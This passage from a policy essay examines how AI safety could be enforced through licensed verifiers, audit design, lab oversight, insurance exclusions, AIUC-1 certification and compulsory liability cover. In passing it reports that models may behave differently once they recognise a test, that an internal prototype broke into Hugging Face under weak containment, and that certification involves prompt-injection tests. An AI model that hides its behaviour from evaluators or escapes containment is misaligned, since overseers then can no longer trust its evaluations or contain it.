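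Ball's mechanism would also be weaker under the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't give developers protection from lawsuits. If their IVO lost its licence, they would have no such protection to lose and would mainly have the trouble of hiring another IVO. The bill does give the IVO a good reason to be candid. If a model it verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, the IVO loses its licence unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer had ignored it.

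Weil argues more broadly that, to revoke licences sensibly, a public body would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, he says, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers. He would rather have liability insurers do the checking, since they would pay for their own mistakes.

This goes a little too far, because supervising verifiers takes less work than replacing them. If six developers each received two reports a year, the government could have somebody else repeat one report in five, or two or three a year, instead of 12 full assessments. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings.

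Lawsuits would put little pressure on the IVOs, because the bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophes unless someone can prove that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. One argument for immunity is that UL avoided testing woodstoves for creosote partly because it feared lawsuits. But an IVO that made a careless mistake in good faith would have little to lose except its licence and reputation.

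Weil adds that shielding developers from liability makes leniency worse. A developer that can be sued has a reason to reduce risk in any cost-effective way, but with a shield it has a reason to do only what earns the certificate. Ball told readers that the shield could be softened. For example, above a certain amount of damage, courts might presume that a certified developer had been careful but let victims prove otherwise. He doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes anyway, because companies tend to ignore a risk that would bankrupt them. If he is right, the quality of the check beforehand matters more, because the threat of lawsuits is a weak safeguard against catastrophe.

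### When factories in Gujarat stopped choosing their auditors

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected company no longer picks the inspector. The state required polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from a private firm, which the factory chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and 473 factories for two years. About half of the factories kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things together:

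- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of money from the factory.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors often reported a figure just below the limit, which made the factory look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

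Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Some firms audited factories in both groups. They reported more truthfully at the factories the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This strongly supports Weil's diagnosis. It also shows that a remedy can work without insurers, because nobody in the experiment had to pay for the damage that pollution caused.

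### How far the result carries to AI

A government could copy most of this design by charging developers a levy, pooling the money, and assigning each developer an IVO at random from those with the right skills. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would already collect fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Assigning the IVOs would take an amendment, because the bill requires developers to hire their own.

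Supporters of regulatory markets, who count on competition, might object that random assignment would stop IVOs from competing for clients. IVOs could still compete for licences, and the government could assign more work to those whose findings others could reproduce.

Repeating an assessment is harder for AI, though. An engineer in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and compare two numbers with a legal limit. Some claims about AI are almost as easy to check. If an IVO reports that a model cannot get out of its test environment, a second team can try to get it out. But no instrument could show that an IVO was wrong to conclude that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model may also behave differently once it recognises a test.

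AI also has far fewer firms to compare. The researchers studied hundreds of factories, so they could see a pattern of false reports even if some individual readings were unreliable. A disputed report on an AI developer might reflect dishonesty, a difficult judgement or bad luck, and with six developers and perhaps five IVOs, there may be too few reports to tell which.

Central payment may also do less to keep assessors independent in AI, because many of the people qualified to assess a frontier model have worked for a developer or might want to. An assessor paid from a neutral pool may still hope for a job at the company being assessed. Ball's proposal recognises this problem. Possible remedies include requiring assessors to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of an IVO's staff come from the industry.

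Finally, the factories cleaned up because the reports went to a regulator that could punish them. The White House accord has no such regulator, so even an honest auditor would report to a company free to ignore the findings.

The accuracy bonus also raises the question of what verifiers should have to do to earn it. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market in which AI companies choose their regulators and the government sets the regulators' incentives. It warns against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies can adapt to how closely they are being watched, and a regulator whose clients behave well would earn nothing. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. This rule is sensible, but it still requires the government to find out what the regulators missed.

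### Can a government supervise private testers?

The CPSC already supervises a large market of this kind. A 2008 law requires companies that make or import children's products to certify them based on tests by laboratories the agency has approved. GAO's *Opportunities to Strengthen Oversight of Toxic Substances in Children's Products* (2026) describes how the CPSC oversees those laboratories.

The agency had approved 702 laboratories by September 2025. It relies on outside accreditors to judge the laboratories' competence, because doing that itself would have taken too much money and staff. Laboratories renew their approval every two years, mainly by showing that their accreditation is current.

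That did not prevent fraud. In 2022 the CPSC withdrew approval from two laboratories, one for issuing false test reports and the other for putting a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports. The agency seldom finds such problems on its own. Of the 21 investigations of laboratories it opened between 2014 and August 2025, 19 began with information from outsiders.

The CPSC could have looked for warning signs in its own records. If toys passed by one laboratory keep failing inspections at the border, for example, the agency has reason to investigate either the laboratory or the documents. A 2018 study by the agency had found that products tested by certain laboratories broke the rules more often. But it regularly checks for such patterns only among laboratories owned by manufacturers, which made up 37 of the 702. Officials told GAO that it did not do so for the other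 665, or 95 per cent, mainly because it lacked resources.

Both laboratories that lost approval in 2022 were what the CPSC calls independent, meaning that no manufacturer or government owned them. A laboratory can meet that definition and still depend on manufacturers for all its income. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that IVOs be independent of the AI industry could have the same weakness if the department's rules focus on ownership.

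The 2008 law also requires the agency to review its lead limits at least every five years, but it had never done so since they took effect in 2009 and 2011. It again blamed limited resources. A government that licenses IVOs to keep up with AI would still have to keep updating its own rules for them.

The Commerce Department would have an easier job in one respect, because it would supervise a handful of IVOs instead of 702 laboratories. It could read every report and know the people who wrote it. But the CPSC has a fixed limit for lead, 100 parts per million in most cases, and its inspectors can screen a toy on the spot with handheld devices. If the CPSC struggled to spot bad laboratories with those advantages, the department will need its own expert staff, even for a few IVOs.

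GAO recommended that the CPSC develop a way to use its violation records to assess the risks from independent and government laboratories, and the CPSC agreed. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The first report would be due within a year of the law's passage, possibly before any developer had been required to hire an IVO.

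## Insurers and large buyers as enforcers of AI standards

An insurer loses money if it misjudges an AI company's risk, so it has a reason to check carefully that a hired verifier lacks. A large buyer can pressure the company by refusing to sign a contract. Either could make a voluntary standard hard to avoid, even without a new law, as fire insurers did with UL's label and Amazon did with a safety standard for hoverboards.

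### How a premium can pay for a safety measure

An insurer can enforce a standard in several ways:

- It can exclude a risk, meaning that the policy doesn't pay for it, and restore the cover for customers who meet the standard.
- It can make a safeguard a condition of cover and reject a claim if the customer had switched it off.
- It can inspect the customer before selling the policy and while the policy runs.
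- It can charge less to customers who meet the standard.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle refunds, with a 2 per cent chance each year of an error that costs $5 million. The average loss is $100,000 a year, which is also the premium for a policy that pays up to $5 million, if we ignore the insurer's costs and profit. Having staff approve large refunds would halve the risk.

| Safety measure | Yearly cost | Average loss prevented per year | Discount | Does the discount cover the cost? |
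|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve large refunds | $30,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| The same, but the insurer doubts that it works | $30,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Staff approve every refund | $120,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 | No |
| A safeguard that halves a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 billion loss | $200,000 | $500,000 | $250 | No |

The third measure isn't worth its cost, so the discount gives the right incentive. In the second row, a worthwhile measure goes unused because the insurer can't tell whether it works, and a trustworthy certificate could solve that problem. A certificate would not help in the last row because the insurer can lose only $5 million of the $10 billion. It expects to pay $500 a year for the catastrophe, so halving the risk saves it $250.

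An uninsured company that could afford the $5 million would already have a $50,000 incentive to approve large refunds. A flat premium removes that incentive, and the discount only restores it. Insurance is better than no insurance when the insurer understands the risk better than the company does, or when the company could not pay for the damage itself.

### AI exclusions and AI policies

In the past, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so insurers would have paid for many AI-related losses by default. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), which compares it to the way ordinary policies covered hacking losses twenty years ago. Insurers then excluded those losses and sold separate cyber policies.

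Insurers particularly worry about one mistake repeated many times. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated AI camera on a production line passes an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professionals' mistakes. The exclusion applies to almost any use or development of AI, including a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims, according to a Financial Times report cited by S&P Global.

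Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, followed in January 2026 with three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation if they arise out of generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* gives the definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model "with the ability to create content or responses". An insurer might argue that the camera in Lyons's example meets this definition, since a verdict on each part is a kind of response.

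It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. A Verisk executive who helped write them told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies were still silent on AI. In November, Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers were removing AI cover faster than they were adding it. Both can be true if the exclusions are spreading but still uncommon.

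Insurers have had few claims to learn from. The head of Marsh, an insurance broker, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lawsuits are more common, and a study by Gallagher, another broker, found that AI-related suits rose almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025. But most AI litigation so far has been about issues such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so insurers can learn little from it about how often an AI agent will injure someone or wreck a customer's systems.

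An absolute AI exclusion doesn't enforce any standard, because a customer who installs every safeguard still has no cover for AI losses. Fire insurers, by contrast, offered cover to people who used labelled goods. AI exclusions could lead to similar enforcement if they push companies towards separate AI policies, whose sellers can set conditions for cover.

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, according to Weil. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes a Canadian firm that sells only AI liability insurance, on behalf of insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Its policies cover losses from algorithmic errors, false statements by generative AI, and "model drift", when a model's performance worsens over time. But Kenneally says most companies haven't bought such a policy, so the sellers do not yet have the reach that fire insurers had.

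### AIUC-1, a standard with its own insurer

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a standard, a certificate and an insurance policy. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Neely (2026) reports in *AIUC $40m* that the company has since raised $40 million.

Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements for AI agents, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. AIUC tests how the agent behaves, whereas UL Solutions was only reviewing documents for UL 3115 as of May. According to KPMG (2026), AIUC ran more than 900 tests on a platform belonging to the accounting firm. Some were attempts to make the agent state falsehoods, and others used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that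 the agent reads.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence every year. Sensiba, one of the auditing firms, says AIUC also updates the standard quarterly. A quarterly pace is sensible because, if the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 between quarterly tests, compared with ten between yearly ones. Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited, says certification usually takes four to eight weeks.

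Besides KPMG, the certified companies include Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1.

An AIUC-1 certificate covers less than a list of certified companies suggests. KPMG's, for example, covers one platform. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the maker decides which agent to submit and with which tools. He adds that a company can meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone.

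AIUC's financial interests are a bigger concern. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, whom the makers choose, and helps makers close the gaps it finds. In a single press release, KPMG announced both its certificate and its entry into the consortium that helps shape the standard. Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008.

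AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This holds only for certified companies that also buy the insurance, and only for the part of each loss that AIUC itself has to pay. If a certified but uninsured agent fails, AIUC has already collected its fee and risks only its reputation.

Outside bodies are becoming more involved in AI certification. In October 2026 the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The best evidence that AIUC-1 works would be a lower rate of insurance claims for certified agents than for similar uncertified ones, but there are so few AI claims that this comparison will take years.

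### Do insurers reduce harm elsewhere?

In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers have repeatedly made new technologies safer. Dattani and Kvist cofounded AIUC, and Trout consults for it. They cite UL and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers set up in 1959 and which rates cars for crash safety. They credit the institute with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in road deaths per mile during the twentieth century. But seat belts, federal rules and better roads also contributed, and much of the century had passed before the institute existed.

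In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers are often better than regulators at collecting the information needed to set standards, check compliance and decide on penalties. Insurers see claims from thousands of customers, and competition gives them a reason to price risk accurately. Ben-Shahar and Logue would extend insurers' role to areas such as food safety.

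In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurance is good at spreading losses but doubt that it does much to prevent them. Inspecting customers is expensive, and rivals may copy any method an insurer finds for preventing a loss. An insurer can often protect itself more cheaply by raising the price, capping the payout or excluding the risk, as many insurers are now doing with AI.

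The evidence supports each side in different markets. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20 per cent when a state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. The insurers based their prices on risk, so owners had a reason to replace bad tanks.

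Car insurance had the opposite effect in the United States from 1970 to 1998, according to *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia. They found that wider coverage increased traffic deaths, which they attribute to insured drivers taking less care. Insurers in those years could not watch how someone drove, whereas they can look up the age of a tank.

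Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to AI, and its record is mixed. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. They found that few insurers trusted their own data enough to base prices on it, and some looked to competitors' prices instead. Customers did become safer once many insurers started to demand basic protections, such as a second proof of identity at login, but this happened only after ransomware losses rose sharply around 2020.

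Insurers also have trouble learning why an attack succeeded. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, used more than 60 interviews and found that lawyers often restrict what investigators write down after a breach, because opponents might use it in court.

Abraham and Schwarcz's account fits frontier AI better for now, because insurers have few claims to study and no simple way to observe how risky a model is. Ben-Shahar and Logue's account may eventually fit routine losses, such as wrong refunds, which will be frequent enough for an insurer to learn from.

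### Weil's proposal for compulsory insurance

Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and would give the insurer the role that current bills give to an IVO. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, but it would not have to judge AI models itself. The insurer would monitor the developer and could refuse to continue cover unless the developer fixed a problem. Developers would remain fully open to lawsuits.

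He wants the insurance to be compulsory because bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose. A developer worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $60 billion of harm or $600 billion, so it has little reason to buy cover for the difference.

One objection is that nobody has the loss records to price AI coverage. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had such records. They need only a price at which they are willing to offer coverage, and they can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate, so a developer could lower its premium by being more open.

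The nuclear example is weaker because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also limited the industry's liability and promised government money above what private insurers would cover, so insurers never had to price the worst accident. Cyber insurers did sell policies without good data, and then had unexpected losses from ransomware.

Insurers might also charge every developer a high premium, or refuse to sell at all, because they can't tell careful developers from careless ones. Weil says that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That is true only if the premium is high because of the developer's conduct, rather than because the insurer can't assess it.

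AI also changes faster than most insured risks. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover the whole developer instead of a single model. A major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let people download a model, would trigger a new assessment during the year. The existing policy would cover minor updates.

This avoids the problem of certificates lapsing with each update, but the triggers matter more than the yearly renewal because AI can change a lot within a year. The insurer would also need to hear about internal prototypes like the one that broke into Hugging Face. A yearly policy also works poorly for downloadable models, because people can keep using a copy after its developer stops paying premiums or goes out of business.

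The hardest objection concerns tail risk, a very unlikely loss so large that no insurer or company could pay for it. Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect it, because beyond a certain size the insurer goes bankrupt too. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much. He offers several partial remedies:

- Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and the government would oversee the risks that premiums leave out.
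- All frontier developers would share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them caused, as owners of nuclear reactors do.
- The government would pay part of the largest losses, as it does for terrorism.
- Courts would award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe that nearly happened.

Shared liability would give each developer a reason to watch its rivals. It would also make more money available to pay claims, but not $16 trillion. The terrorism programme caps total payouts at $100 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of that. Congress could set a higher cap for AI, but public money compensates victims without giving the developer a reason to be careful, unless the developer pays for the guarantee.

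Punitive damages for near misses are more promising because courts would impose them while the developer could still pay. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so the developer would have to pay them itself. But a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which insurers find difficult.

Finally, Weil replies that the same precautions often prevent both small and large losses. He cites the Hugging Face breach, where weak containment and reduced safeguards were the kind of failures that could lead to something much worse. In the earlier example, the $200,000 safeguard earned a discount of only $250 for reducing the chance of a catastrophe. If it also prevented $250,000 a year in ordinary claims, the insurer would have good reason to offer a larger discount. Weil's argument is plausible for containment and security,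 but less so for safeguards against misuse such as help with a biological weapon, because such misuse may produce no small claims before the first disaster.

### Corporate buyers, governments and platforms

A company that buys AI agents can demand a certificate, as electrical contractors once demanded UL's label. Trout and colleagues say that AI vendors already need insurance to win contracts with large companies. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, began letting companies display the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. The mark is optional (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and the organisation also contributes to the standard. Neither its announcement nor KPMG's names a customer that rejected an agent for lacking the certificate.

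Buyers have quickly obtained protection against their own losses. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to cover customers sued by copyright owners over the output of its AI tools. Within months, competitors including OpenAI and Adobe offered the same protection because customers had come to expect it.

Insurers and large buyers have much less reason to pay to prevent other people's losses than their own. Suppose a certified agent costs a company $50,000 more a year than an uncertified one. The certified agent saves the company an average of $20,000 in losses and saves outsiders $200,000, for example because it is harder to turn against other companies' computers. The total savings far exceed the extra cost, but a company that counts only its own losses will buy the cheaper agent. That changes if outsiders can successfully sue the buyer, because the buyer or its insurer then pays for their losses,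 though it may be difficult to prove which agent did the damage.

A government has more reason to consider outsiders, because they are often its own citizens. American federal agencies already require approval for the cloud services they use, under a 2011 programme called FedRAMP. A provider generally has to pass an independent security assessment first. The assessment covers the protection of data and systems, not whether an AI model gives dangerous advice, but agencies could use the same process to require an AI certificate.

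App stores and cloud marketplaces could act faster because they control what people can find and install. So far they tend to rely on their own rules. Since 2024, for example, Google's app store has required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. This helps after a failure but doesn't require anyone to test the app beforehand.

An AI supplier can cut off a product that uses its model. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported in *Trouble in Toyland* that an AI teddy bear called Kumma had talked to the group's testers about sex and told them where to find knives. The compulsory tests for children's toys cover hazards such as lead and small parts, but not what a toy might say. The maker, FoloToy, stopped selling the bear, and OpenAI, whose model it had used, suspended the company's access.

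Suspending access could also affect bears already in people's homes. But OpenAI acted because outsiders had publicly reported a failure, not because the bear lacked a certificate. FoloToy resumed selling the bear later that month after its own safety review.
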